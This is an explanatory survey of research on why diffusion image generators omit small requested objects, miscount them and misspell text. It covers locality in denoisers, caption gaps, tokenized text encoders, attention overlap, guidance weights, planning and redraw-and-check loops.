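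The dot experiment is the closest direct evidence that the type of noise affects the count of tiny elements. But the error there was extra dots rather than missing ones, and the pictures had no coarse scene for the dots to belong to. In a street scene, a sign has to go with its post, and a model that generates both at once can't form the post first and fit the sign to it. Results on ordinary pictures were mixed. On photographs of churches, EqualSNR did better in one matched pair of runs, with an FID of 19.8 against 23.2 for white noise, and white noise did better in the other, with 20.1 against 24.1.

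Randono's proposal is similar, with noise that follows the power law of natural pictures, but his paper is theoretical and leaves training to a follow-up. *Learning What Matters* (2025) also shapes the training noise by frequency, to steer what a model learns best. *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* (2026) changes only generation. Some samplers add a little fresh noise at each step, and this one directs that noise toward the frequency bands that are not yet settled in the picture. None of this work has yet been shown to reduce missing signs or misspelled words in a large text-to-image model.

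### A separate network for detail

Some developers keep the noise levels unchanged and give fine detail its own part of the system. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built *DiP*, which works directly on pixels. Its transformer processes the picture in patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a small no-entry sign could fit inside one patch. When they trained such a transformer by itself to memorize a single photograph, it learned the layout and colors but left the picture blurry. They attribute the blur to packing all the pixels of a patch into one list of numbers.

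One remedy adds a small network that predicts the detail inside each patch from the transformer's output for that patch and the patch's noisy pixels. It increases the number of parameters by 0.3%, and the complete model reached an FID of 1.79 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. The two networks train together and both run at every noise level, so they divide the work by spatial scale rather than by noise level.

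For the street scene, such a network could sharpen the white bar on the red disc. But it processes each patch separately, so it relies on the transformer to determine that the patch should contain a sign. *HDGlyph* (2025) instead renders small text in a separate stage at higher resolution, where each letter covers more cells. By the threshold formula, doubling a letter's width doubles the relative noise at which it emerges, so its shape can settle earlier, with more generation steps remaining.

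## Why locally correct parts add up to wrong words and wrong counts

Some errors in a picture show only when several parts are considered together. A street scene can have two perfect no-entry signs where the prompt asked for one, and every letter in the misspelling "quesstion" can be well formed. A denoiser can make these errors because it tends to decide each part of an image from nearby parts only, a tendency called locality.

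As a rough calculation, suppose a model generates distant parts of a picture independently. If the street has four places where the requested sign could hang, and each gets a sign with probability 1/4, the pictures contain one sign on average, but 32% have no sign, 42% have exactly one, and 26% have two or more. Independence therefore produces both omissions and duplicates, even though no street corner looks wrong by itself. Real denoisers pass some information between distant parts, so their actual error rates depend on how much they pass.

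### A perfect denoiser would copy its training pictures

Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from the fact that any training set is finite, so the distribution that an ideal denoiser would reproduce is only a list of pictures. For a noisy image x_t and training pictures y_1, y_2, and so on, the best estimate of the clean image is

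x̂_0 = Σ_i W_i · y_i, where W_i is proportional to exp(−‖x_t − √ᾱ_t · y_i‖² / [2(1−ᾱ_t)])

The weight W_i is the probability that the noisy image began as training picture y_i. During generation, the image moves toward the pictures with the largest weights, which raises those weights further, until one picture has nearly all the weight and the output is a copy of it.

Such a generator would never draw a six-fingered hand unless its training set included one, but it would also never draw anything new. Everything original in a generated picture therefore comes from the network failing to reach the ideal. Kamb and Ganguli looked for a kind of failure that would still give sensible pictures and found it in two properties of convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole image. One is locality, which here means that the estimate for a pixel depends only on a patch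 around it. The other is equivariance, which means that the same rule applies at every position, so a patch of sky can turn up anywhere in the picture.

The best estimate under these two constraints has the same form as before, with patches in place of whole pictures. It compares each pixel's noisy surroundings with every training patch of the same size and moves the pixel toward the center pixels of the best matches. Pixels far apart can end up matching patches from different training pictures. Kamb and Ganguli prove that every pixel in the finished image equals the center pixel of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings. They call the result a patch mosaic.

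Their simplest example has a training set of two pictures, one all black and one all white. An ideal denoiser could produce only those two. A local denoiser with patches of 3 by 3 pixels can produce any picture in which each pixel has the majority color of its own patch, and there are vast numbers of these. Every training picture has a single color, but almost all the new pictures mix black and white.

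*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the theory to diffusion models that work with a fixed list of codes instead of continuous numbers. With K codes, a grid of H by W positions has K^(H·W) possible arrangements, but a patch of w by w has only K^(w²). For two colors, a 3-by-3 patch has 512 arrangements, while a 32-by-32 picture has 2^1024, a number with 309 digits. According to the paper, this reduction is how such models generalize beyond their training pictures. But the models also lose rules about the whole picture, because those rules distinguish between arrangements that look identical patch by patch.

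### Trousers with three legs

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory by giving their formula and a trained convolutional network the same starting noise and comparing the finished pictures pixel by pixel. The training sets were small images of digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces. The researchers measured agreement by r², the share of the variation in pixel values that the formula accounts for. The median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best-matched network on each dataset, but as low as 0.89 for some other combinations of network and dataset. They fitted only the patch size at each noise level.

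The fitted patches shrank during generation, to less than about 5 pixels across in the final stretch. Some of the networks trained on clothes drew trousers with three legs and shirts with three arms, and the formula produced the same faults from the same noise. When the patches are that small, a region on the left develops into a trouser leg without information about how many legs the rest of the picture already has.

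Together with the noise thresholds in the last section, this suggests that small details may emerge too late to be coordinated across the image. While the noise is heavy, the patches are wide enough to coordinate distant parts, but small objects are still invisible. By the time an object the size of the no-entry sign emerges, the patches may be too narrow to include the other places where a sign could go. This is a hypothesis about the street scene, because it extends a pattern from tiny images to large ones.

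The local formula fits networks with attention less well, as expected, because attention is not local. On 100 pictures from a network with attention layers, its median r² fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that copies training pictures. In the largest group of results, the network with attention drew a coherent object where the local formula gave a jumble of well-matched patches. Kamb and Ganguli do not have a theory of how attention does this.

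### Four digits that should add up

A network that can use the whole picture may still not do so. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* with pictures of four handwritten digits, two above and two below. The top pair always had the same sum as the bottom pair, as in 2 + 9 = 7 + 4. Of the 670 sets of digits that obey this rule, the researchers held back 200 and trained two networks, a U-Net with attention and a transformer, on pictures of the other 470.

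Both networks soon drew clear digits, but in combinations that broke the rule. After long training, about 90% of the transformer's pictures followed the rule, compared with 20.6% of the U-Net's and about 7% expected if each digit were chosen independently. However, fewer than 0.5% of either network's pictures showed one of the 200 valid sets held back from training, compared with 2% expected from random digits. The transformer had therefore memorized its sums, and neither network showed any sign of learning to add.

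To measure locality directly, Lu and colleagues define the local dependency ratio. For a region R of the picture, such as the square with the top-left digit, it is

LDR = E [ (sum of squared effects of inputs inside R on the output in R) / (sum of squared effects of all inputs on the output in R) ]

An "effect" here is a derivative, the change in one output number per small change in one input number. E is the average over noisy pictures. The ratio is 1 if the network's output for the digit depends only on the digit's own square, and 0.25 if all four squares matter equally.

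In the U-Net, the ratio for the top-left digit stayed above 0.75 throughout training. In the transformer, it started high and then dropped between 30,000 and 50,000 training steps, while the share of correct sums rose quickly. To reproduce a memorized set of four digits, the network has to coordinate all four squares.

### Why pairs of symbols can hide a rule

Lu and colleagues explain the bias with an even simpler rule. Take three symbols, each +1 or −1, whose product is always +1. The valid combinations are (+, +, +), (+, −, −), (−, +, −) and (−, −, +). Each symbol is positive half the time, and any two show all four pairs of signs equally often. Knowing one symbol therefore doesn't help predict another, but knowing two determines the third.

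Training improves a network through many small adjustments, but making one output depend slightly on one other symbol does not lower the loss here. Lu and colleagues prove that if each output of a two-layer network depends only on its own position, further training on such data never changes that. They also prove that a wide network with small initial weights moves close to this state early in training. It then draws each symbol separately, and for this rule, it is right half the time by chance.

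Their experiments with pictures of brackets match the theory. Each row had to contain an even number of left brackets and an even number of right ones. With 16 brackets per row, the U-Net was still at chance level when training ended. With 8 per row, it memorized many of the training pictures, but 25% of its pictures still broke the rule.

The explanation fits the four digits less well. Lu and colleagues treat any two digits as independent, but the sum rule gives the two top digits a correlation of −1/3, because more bottom pairs add up to a middling sum than to an extreme one. For example, only one of the 670 sets has two zeros on top, while independence would predict about 4.5. The networks could have used this correlation but still did not find the rule, perhaps because 470 distinct examples were too few.

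Some long-range rules are much easier to learn. The U-Net learned to draw brackets that open and close properly, as in "(()())", including sequences that were not in its training set. Lu and colleagues attribute this to strong correlations between the brackets. Training can therefore overcome the tendency toward locality, and a rule is easier to learn if the correlations between individual pairs of symbols partly reflect it.

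English spelling lies in between, because a letter narrows down its neighbors but does little to constrain the far end of a long word. When Lu and colleagues trained a network on pictures of 1,000 common words, it produced invented words such as "profesing" before it memorized the list. A dose on a medicine box is harder because almost any digit can follow any other, so only the prompt can determine the number.

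### Why locality is usually the right choice

Researchers disagree about where locality comes from. Kamb and Ganguli derive it from the design of convolutional networks, while Lu and colleagues attribute it to the course of training. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) cites Lukoianov and colleagues, who found that it comes mainly from correlations in the training data. In photographs, the best clue to what a patch of brick wall looks like is usually the wall around it, so a network trained on photographs would rely on nearby pixels even if its design let it use all of them.

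*Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (2026) gives a more exact condition, based on conditional mutual information, which is how much the distant parts of a picture still reveal about a patch when its surroundings are already known. If this quantity is close to zero, a denoiser that ignores the distant parts loses almost no accuracy. It is close to zero for most of the street scene, but not for the last digit of a sum or for a second no-entry sign when the first is on the far side of the road.

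These accounts are partly compatible. A training loss that weights all pixels equally favors whatever rule predicts most of them well, and for most pixels that rule only needs nearby ones. The few pixels that depend on distant parts of the image make up a tiny share of the loss, as small objects do.

Lu and colleagues also estimated the local dependency ratio for two large open generators as they drew a blackboard with formulas. At the start of a 50-step run, the ratio was 0.93 for FLUX.1-dev and 0.97 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. It then stayed around 0.8 for FLUX.1-dev. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, it was 0.79 in the middle and fell to 0.45 near the end, a drop the researchers could not explain. When the prompt specified a line from *Hamlet*, both models sometimes got the text wrong, and one Stable Diffusion 3.5 image contained "quesstion".

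Even a perfect denoiser would have a fairly high ratio, because the noise in a patch mostly shows up in the patch itself. A high ratio therefore does not prove that a network is making a mistake. The best evidence in the study is the drop during the transformer's training, where we can compare the same network before and after. The figures for the large models show that they work mostly locally, but not that this caused their spelling errors.

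### Two mugs and six fingers

Counting errors are harder to study in models that take prompts, because a wrong count may come from a misread request. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, avoided this by training models without prompts on pictures that followed fixed counting rules. Two of the datasets had 30,000 images each, and every image had at least one object but no more than one of each kind. The objects were triangles, squares and pentagons in one dataset, and rendered mugs, apples and clocks on a table in the other. The third dataset had 5,050 photographs of hands, all with five fingers. A model that had learned these rules would never draw two mugs, an empty table or a six-fingered hand.

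Automatic counters checked the output. For hands, a separate classifier first removed pictures too deformed to count. The table shows the results, in percent, for pictures generated from ordinary random noise. The first three rows use DDIM, a common fast method that adds no noise after the start. The last row uses the original method of Ho and colleagues, which adds a little fresh noise at every step.

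| Steps | Shapes: wrong count | Objects: wrong count | Hands: wrong count | Hands: too deformed | Wrong count among countable hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 18.1 | 15.8 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 9.3 | 13.9 | 12.5 | 15.8 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 14.6 | 10.6 | 16.3 |
| 1,000, with fresh noise | 0.6 | 5.0 | 10.8 | 2.4 | 11.0 |

More steps reduced the errors for shapes and objects, but the share of hands with a wrong number of fingers rose from 13.0% to 14.6% between 25 and 100 steps. Fu and colleagues suggest that extra steps may amplify local inconsistencies. The last column, calculated from their figures, suggests a simpler reason for most of the rise. With more steps, fewer hands were too deformed to count, while the error rate among countable hands barely changed. Locality would predict that extra steps clean up the drawing without correcting the number of fingers, since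 a sixth finger between two others fits its surroundings, although Fu and colleagues did not measure locality.

The slow method did better on every measure. It differs from the fast one in both the number of steps and the fresh noise, so the table cannot show which matters more.

The researchers then ran Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on ten prompts for a single hand. They counted only six or more fingers as an error, because real photographs often hide a finger. Changing the number of steps had much the same effects as in the small model.

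They also tried training a model to generate each hand together with a mask, a silhouette of the same hand. Fingers make up most of the content of a silhouette. At 100 steps, wrong counts fell from 14.6% to 10.5% and deformed hands from 10.6% to 2.3%. The new model had 50% more training steps, so the mask may not account for all of the improvement. Its FID worsened from 25.2 to 34.7.

### How much data a model needs to count

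Small models can learn to count with enough examples. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 90 million parameters on rendered scenes of spheres and cubes. They gave the model the requested value as a code, which removes any difficulty with language. One task was to draw between one and ten spheres, another was to give a sphere and a cube the right colors, and a third was to place one sphere at a given angle from another.

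The models were over 90% accurate on colors and angles at every training set size. On counting, they were almost perfect with 2,000 pictures because they had memorized the training set. Their counting accuracy dropped sharply at 10,000 and 50,000 pictures, which were too many to memorize and too few to learn the general rule, and recovered at 100,000. In a separate comparison of training settings, the standard model reached 96% accuracy with 100,000 pictures.

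The researchers then tested two possible reasons for the difficulty. One was imbalance, since captions in a large web dataset mention small numbers far more often than large ones. When they made pictures with one sphere about 7.5 times as common in training as pictures with ten, the skew mattered much less than the total number of pictures. The other was scene complexity. When they added objects to the color and angle tasks, up to ten per scene, accuracy also fell at 10,000 pictures, though less than for counting. When they restricted each sphere to its own sector of the picture, counting improved markedly at every training set size.

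The improvement from fixed sectors fits the four-places calculation. If a picture of three spheres always has them in the first three sectors, the requested number alone determines what each sector contains. With free placement, what belongs in one region also depends on what is in the others.

These results weaken the claim, in the survey by Vatsa and colleagues, that wrong counts are partly due to the rarity of crowded scenes in training data. But the experiment tested only a mild imbalance. Even the skewed set of 100,000 pictures included 3,000 with ten spheres, so we can't infer much from it about details that appear only a few times in a model's training data.

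The training loss did not reveal the failures. With 10,000 pictures, counting accuracy peaked early and then declined while the loss kept falling, and the largest counts failed first. When the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on about 1,500 captioned pictures, the loss also fell and the model got better at spatial relations, but its counting got worse.

In a further experiment, the researchers held back certain combinations from training, such as seven red spheres, while keeping plenty of pictures with seven spheres and plenty with red ones. Accuracy on the missing combinations fell as they held back more of them. When a model miscounted, it was typically off by one sphere. In more realistic scenes with two objects, a model that had not been trained on a particular pair often drew only one of the objects.

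### Smoothing between clusters

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, propose a different cause of impossible pictures. They began with single numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. When there is little noise, the ideal estimate jumps from one cluster to the next as the noisy input crosses the midpoint between them. A neural network learns a smooth slope instead, so an input near the midpoint can end up at a value such as 1.5, which never occurs in the data. They call this mode interpolation, a mode being a cluster. In-between values became rarer with more training data, more denoising steps and clusters further apart, and disappeared when the exact formula replaced the network.

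A single number has no neighbors, so locality cannot explain this result. Smoothing is a separate source of error.

The evidence is weaker for images. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on images with three columns, where the first could hold a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon. About 5% of the generated images had two shapes of the same kind, which no training image had. Averaging two training images would give two gray squares, not two white ones, so the interpolation cannot have happened in the pixels. The researchers argue that it happened in the network's internal features. On a two-dimensional map of these features, images with two squares lie between images with a square at the top and images with a square at the bottom. Such maps can distort distances, so this is suggestive at best. Locality gives a more direct explanation, which is that the model generated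 a square at the top of the column and another at the bottom independently.

Aithal and colleagues also trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands, and some of the hands it generated had six to eight fingers. They report no blurred hands, which again fits the locality explanation at least as well as the blending one.

Both mechanisms may well operate in the same generator. Smoothing more naturally explains a malformed mark, such as a letter halfway between "c" and "e", while locality better explains a wrong count, such as two perfect no-entry signs, or none, where there should be one.

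Research on mode interpolation has led to a practical test for faulty samples. The estimate of the clean image, x̂_0, kept changing during late steps in faulty samples but had settled by then in good ones. Filtering out the images with the most variation removed 95% of those with duplicate shapes and kept 95% of the correct ones. On about 130 hand pictures that the researchers labeled themselves, the filter removed 80% of the incorrect hands and kept 81% of the correct ones.

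### From small models to the generators of 2026

None of these studies tested a 2026 system. Kamb and Ganguli's closest fits are for networks without attention, and no leading generator uses such a network by itself. The models in the sphere-counting experiments have about 90 million parameters, while the open image generators have billions. The large models in the studies, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, date from 2024.

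A model's size alone does not guarantee correct counts. FLUX.1-dev almost always failed to draw three requested objects in the test by Hayes and colleagues, while the small model trained on 100,000 pictures usually drew the right number of spheres, up to ten. This is probably because the small model only had to learn to count one kind of object on a plain background, while FLUX.1-dev has to count bananas on a plate, cars in a street and anything else a user might request.

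A prompt does not solve the coordination problem either, even though every part of the picture can draw on it. *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a way to study this in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and another large transformer by limiting each image token's attention to a small window of neighboring tokens while leaving its connections to the text open. If the prompt asks for three bananas, every patch still receives that information, but the prompt does not determine which patches should contain them. That has to be coordinated between patches. Some distant information still gets through the small windows, because each layer passes it one window further.

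Results from the strongest closed models show that locality does not set a hard limit. Nano Banana Pro got most of its music images in GenExam fully right, although a single misplaced note could fail an image. Its developers may have overcome locality with more data and larger networks, or sidestepped it by specifying each element's position in text before drawing. In the second case, a region with the instruction "no-entry sign here" can be drawn without information about the rest of the picture, like a sphere in its own sector. Outsiders cannot yet tell which explanation is right.

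## How requested details get lost between the prompt and the image

For a prompt to add a detail to an image, the instruction has to reach the denoiser and change its output. The model learns what "no-entry sign" means from training captions. The text encoder turns the phrase into a list of vectors, which share influence over each cell of the image with the rest of the prompt. A multiplier called guidance then strengthens whatever influence the phrase has left. The sign can be lost at any of these steps. Some newer systems also plan in text before the image network starts and check the picture afterward.

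### What captions leave out

A generator learns what a phrase means from pictures whose captions contain it. A caption for a street photograph usually describes the main subject and omits the 16-pixel sign on the corner, so the network learns that some streets have such signs but doesn't learn to connect them with any words. When a caption does mention a no-entry sign, the sign is probably the subject and fills much of the frame. A prompt for a wide street scene with a small no-entry sign therefore asks for a combination of text and image that may be rare in the training data.

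Captions mention absences even less often. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that about 0.4% of captions in MS COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, contain an explicit negation. In three collections from the web, the share is 1.63% (CC3M), about 2.5% (CC12M) and about 0.6% (LAION-400M). The rates depend on which words count as a negation. A search for "no" would also pick up captions about no-entry signs, which describe something present.

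Rarity alone doesn't explain the failures. LAION-400M has about 400 million captions, so 0.6% is about 2.4 million, far more than the 100,000 pictures from which a small model learned to count spheres. The bigger problem may be what models learn from the other captions. When a caption includes "bottle", the picture almost always shows a bottle, so the word makes a model more likely to draw one, whatever comes before it.

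Xu and colleagues' results fit this account. They asked BAGEL for simple scenes, such as a tidy kitchen counter, and used a vision model to check each image for a particular object. The object appeared in 17% of images when the prompt didn't mention it and in 27% when the prompt ruled it out. With 20 scenes and three seeds each, that ten-point gap could be chance. But ruling the object out in the planning text instead of the prompt also made it appear more often, by 13 points in BAGEL and 12 in Stable Diffusion XL, though it made no difference in a third generator.

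One remedy is to train on longer captions written by a vision-language model. Vatsa and colleagues cite OpenAI's DALL·E 3 (2023) as an attempt to get precise numbers into the training text this way, but they give no figure for how much the better captions helped. They judge that remedies for counting, whether through data or design, often work only for a few objects, and they warn that large amounts of artificial training data have brought only marginal gains. A captioning model can also miss a 16-pixel sign, in which case the longer caption still omits it.

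Training on detailed captions may also mean that users have to write more detailed prompts. A network trained mostly on long descriptions gets fewer examples of short prompts like "a street with a no-entry sign", which could be part of the reason MOSS-Image did so much better with expanded prompts than with users' short requests.

### Word pieces instead of letters

The way text enters the system may also cause misspelled words in the image. Most language models split text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replace each token with a number. The encoder T5 receives "elephant" as the number 17926, which carries no information about the letters in the word.

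In *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022) first tested how well text encoders preserve spelling, without generating images. They froze each language model's encoder and trained only the second network, which writes text from the encoder's output, to spell words. With T5-XXL, the encoder in Google's Imagen generator, this network spelled 66% of the most common English words correctly. With ByT5-XXL, a related encoder that reads text byte by byte, it spelled 98% correctly. T5 did slightly better on less common words than on the most common ones, because most of the common words are a single token and rarer words break into smaller pieces.

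The researchers then trained five image generators on the same pictures for the same number of steps, changing only the text encoder. Each generator made four images for each of 500 prompts of the form "A sign with the word '…' written on it", and a text-recognition program read the results. The byte-based encoders beat the T5 encoders by more than 25 percentage points on the most common words and by more than 30 on the rarest. The true gap is probably larger, because when the researchers checked a sample of the supposed failures by eye, 34% of those from ByT5-XXL were actually correct, against 9% of those from T5-XXL.

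Only the T5 models produced misspellings like "demonstrafied" and "accomidate", which are plausible for a model that lacks the exact spelling. All the models dropped, repeated or merged letters, as in "experimets", and Liu and colleagues attribute these errors to the image network. For at least 10% of the most common words, the T5 models got the word wrong in all four images, which never happened with the ByT5 models.

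The byte-based models followed general prompts less closely, and they were more likely to leave out a requested object or paint a banana yellow when the prompt said red. Human raters preferred the T5-XXL model's match to the prompt on 60% of general prompts. Giving the generator the output of both T5-XXL and a small ByT5 kept the gains in spelling and closed most of the gap on other prompts, while making the encoder only 4.8% larger.

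These generators made images of 64 by 64 pixels, and newer ones mostly use general language models as text encoders, such as Qwen3.5-9B in MOSS-Image. Liu and colleagues had already found that a large enough language model can learn to spell even though it reads tokens instead of letters. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, spelled over 99% of English words correctly, while its 8-billion-parameter version managed between 62% and 84%. Today's smaller models may spell better than models of that size did in 2022, but this has not been shown for the encoders in image generators.

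An image network can also learn spelling from pictures. FLUX.1-dev still uses T5-XXL, yet it got 84% of three-token texts right in tests by Hayes and colleagues. Training data helps with spelling in a way that it does not with absences. In a sample of 100 LAION pictures, Liu and colleagues found text in about 71, and in around 60% the caption corresponded to the text in the picture. Rare words remain hard. OpenAI's advice to spell unusual names letter by letter fits this account, since each letter then reaches the model as its own token.

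Older encoders also cut long prompts short. Stable Diffusion XL's reads only the first 77 tokens. Xu and colleagues had a language model write detailed plans for it, and 93% of the plans exceeded that limit. When they cut the plans at the limit and generated the images again, 272 of 286 were byte-for-byte identical to the originals. In another test, they moved the sentence giving an object's color behind 71 words of boilerplate, and the share of images with the right color fell from 67% to 20%, about the rate with no color instruction. The accuracy of BAGEL, which accepts much longer text, did not fall. If a Stable Diffusion XL user mentions the no-entry sign at the end of a long paragraph, the image network may therefore never receive that detail.

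### Words that compete for the same place

In the older Stable Diffusion models, the prompt acts on the picture through cross-attention. At each position in the grid, the model scores the words of the prompt and turns the scores into weights by the exponential rule described earlier. The weights at each position add up to 1, so a word can gain influence there only if others lose it. If "wall" scores 2 points higher than "sign", it gets e² ≈ 7.4 times as much weight.

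Marioriyad, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Overlap Is Responsible for The Entity Missing Problem*, compared three ways a model's attention could cause a requested object to go missing from an image. The object's word might get too little attention overall, its attention might be spread too thinly across the picture, or its attention might fall on the same places as another object's. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 190 prompts such as "a cat and a vase", measured the attention patterns, and used a question-answering model to check whether both objects appeared. All three problems were correlated with missing objects, overlap most strongly.

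Correlation could not settle the matter, because a failing image might have messy attention for some other reason. So the researchers changed the attention directly. During the first 25 of 50 steps, they nudged the noisy picture z in the direction that reduces a measure of overlap 𝓛:

z ← z − α · ∇𝓛

where α is the step size. The most effective measure was the distance between the centers of the two objects' attention maps, which the nudge increases. They compared it with Attend-and-Excite, an earlier method that strengthens the word with the weakest attention.

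| Method | Requested objects fully present, two per prompt (human raters) | Images with all objects, two per prompt (automatic check) | Images with all objects, three per prompt (automatic check) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 54.7% | 40.0% | 15.2% |
| Strengthening the weakest word | 57.9% | 76.5% | 52.9% |
| Moving the objects' attention apart | 70.2% | 88.2% | 73.6% |

Adding a term for weak attention to the best-performing method gained only 0.8 points. Overlap was therefore the best supported of the three explanations. But strengthening the weakest word also fixed many images on the automatic check, so the experiment doesn't establish Marioriyad and colleagues' claim that overlap is the root cause.

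Their prompts name two or three objects of similar importance, which can stand side by side. A no-entry sign has to stay in its street, so its attention will overlap with that of the wall or post behind it. The word "sign" needs to get the most attention within its own small patch. Newer generators also process words and image cells in one shared attention step, so words compete with image cells as well as with each other. Weak attention seems to matter more there, at least for the tiny objects that Jeong and colleagues recovered by raising the layout's share of attention.

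Separating the objects improved their count less. On prompts that asked for one to four of each of two objects, the average count error with Stable Diffusion 2 fell only from 2.74 to 2.09.

### Pushing harder on the prompt

Nearly every diffusion model has a setting for how strongly the prompt steers the image. Its usual form is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans proposed in 2021. During training, developers blank out the caption for a fraction of the pictures, so the same network learns to estimate the noise with a prompt c and without one (∅). At each generation step, the program runs it both ways and exaggerates the difference:

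ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅) + w · [ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅)]

A guidance weight w of 1 gives the ordinary estimate given the prompt. Marioriyad and colleagues used a weight of 7.5, and Liu and colleagues used 30 for their generators.

An idealized calculation shows what w can and cannot do. Let o_∅ be the odds that a street picture has a no-entry sign without a prompt, and o_c the odds with the prompt but no guidance. If guidance worked exactly as intended, and the sign were independent of the rest of the picture, the odds would become

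o_w = o_∅ · (o_c / o_∅)^w

Suppose one street in ten has a sign when there is no prompt. The table gives the resulting chance of a sign.

| Chance of a sign with the prompt alone (w = 1) | w = 3 | w = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.8% | over 99.9% |
| 12% | 17% | 34% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

Guidance amplifies the difference the prompt makes to the network's prediction, so it works very well when the words for a detail, such as a sign, already have a clear effect. It helps somewhat when their effect is weak. If the encoder cut the words off or the network never learned them, no part of that difference concerns the sign, and amplifying it has no effect on the sign. Real samplers follow the idealized formula only roughly, but this last result doesn't depend on the formula holding exactly.

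The weight w also applies to the whole prompt at once. Raising it enough to make a faint sign appear increases the prompt's influence on the parked cars and the afternoon light just as much, and Liu and colleagues note that higher weights improve the match to the prompt but reduce variety. Another obstacle is that early in generation, when the noise is heavy, the prompt's effect on the sign is spread faintly over every place it could hang. A larger w strengthens that effect everywhere without choosing a spot, so it may produce two signs as easily as one.

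Guidance can make errors worse when a prompt asks for something to be left out. If "no bottle" makes a bottle more likely, a larger w amplifies the mistake. Many tools therefore offer a negative prompt, which replaces the empty caption ∅ with the unwanted word, so the formula pushes away from that word. Vatsa and colleagues caution that the object may still appear.

### What planning adds

Systems such as GPT Image 2, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0, work on the prompt before generating the image. According to The Next Web, the system plans the composition and how its elements are arranged in space, and its thinking mode also verifies the output. The plan could therefore list a requested sign explicitly, or the check could detect that the sign is missing.

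OpenAI's system card compares the thinking and instant modes only on safety. Given prompts designed to provoke forbidden images, the instant mode produced them 22.0% of the time and the thinking mode 6.7%, before any filtering. OpenAI attributes the gap to training that turns harmful requests into safe ones. Reasoning before drawing can change what the picture contains, but these figures don't measure whether counts or labels come out right.

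The best evidence on that comes from Xu and colleagues' tests of three open models. They gave the models vague prompts and put the specifics in the plan: an object's color, a count, a left-right relation and something to leave out. One of the three, T2I-R1, had been trained by trial and error to reason before drawing. The table shows how many percentage points each instruction added to the share of images that complied, compared with a plan without that instruction.

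| Instruction in the plan | BAGEL | T2I-R1 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | +58 | +53 | +45 |
| Count | +17 | +15 | +10 |
| Left or right | +2 | +7 | −7 |
| Absence | −13 | 0 | −12 |

The images showed the requested color but mostly missed the other details. The planning step caused only a small part of this loss. Even when the researchers moved the same sentences into BAGEL's prompt, only 43% of images had exactly two objects, compared with 18% when nothing specified a number. The image network could not reliably draw two objects however it received the request.

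On GenEval, whose prompts state the composition explicitly, BAGEL's own reasoning raised its position score from 0.848 to 0.914, but its counting score stayed at about 0.47 with every kind of plan. Across the 20 test scenes, only two of the plans it wrote unprompted contained a number, and none specified what should be on the left or right.

Better planning does not always produce better images either. *Tree-of-Thoughts Reasoning for Text-to-Image In-Context Learning* (2026) had a model consider one, two, three or five candidate lines of reasoning at each stage. Image scores peaked at two candidates on one measure and three on another. The paper attributes this partly to an image network that follows instructions only loosely.

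All of these plans were written in prose. Xu and colleagues expect their findings not to carry over to plans that give coordinates, which skip the step of turning words into positions. MOSS-Image's layout lists are plans of this kind. But *ABACUS* (2026) reports that methods based on planned layouts often still leave out some objects or produce stiff arrangements when the count is high. GPT Image 2 may use a similar structure, but OpenAI has not said. Even with planning, it can struggle with origami guides and Rubik's Cubes, which OpenAI acknowledged, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation*. Every small colored square on a Rubik's Cube has a required position.

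### Checking and redrawing

A system can also make several pictures and keep one that passes a check. If each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N attempts is right is 1 − (1−p)^N. With BAGEL's 47% on counting as p, eight attempts would give a 99.4% chance of at least one correct picture.

That figure is far too optimistic, because failures cluster. A generator that misspells a word in all four images, as the T5 models did with some common words, will probably misspell it in a fifth. Generating the image again works best on sporadic errors, such as a dropped letter.

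The checker makes mistakes as well. Let a be the chance that it accepts a correct image and b the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Among the images it accepts, the share that are correct is

p·a / [p·a + (1−p)·b]

With p = 0.47, a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, this is 80%, and further attempts do not raise it. *ABACUS* makes the same criticism of methods that use a separate vision-language model as the critic. It instead uses a single model to generate, count and verify, and the counting part rewards the generating part during training. This removes the outside critic, but a model that confuses six apples with seven would presumably reward either count.

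*MODUS* (2026) uses a simple check. The model generates several candidate images, tries to locate the requested objects in each one, and keeps the image in which it is most confident. Its confidence often reflected whether the objects were present and, to some extent, their approximate number and position. The only evidence is a set of example images, so the success rate is unknown, and approximate accuracy is a weak standard for a count.

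Gains from redrawing need a control for the number of pictures, just as gains from planning need a control for the length of the text. A loop that corrects an image four times has four chances to get it right. *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (2026) controls for this by fixing a budget of B = T × M operations, for T rounds of correction on each of M parallel attempts. In each round, a critic examines the image and proposes a next action, such as starting over, along with a new instruction. A budget of eight allows either eight independent pictures or two pictures with four rounds each, so comparing the two can isolate what the corrections add.

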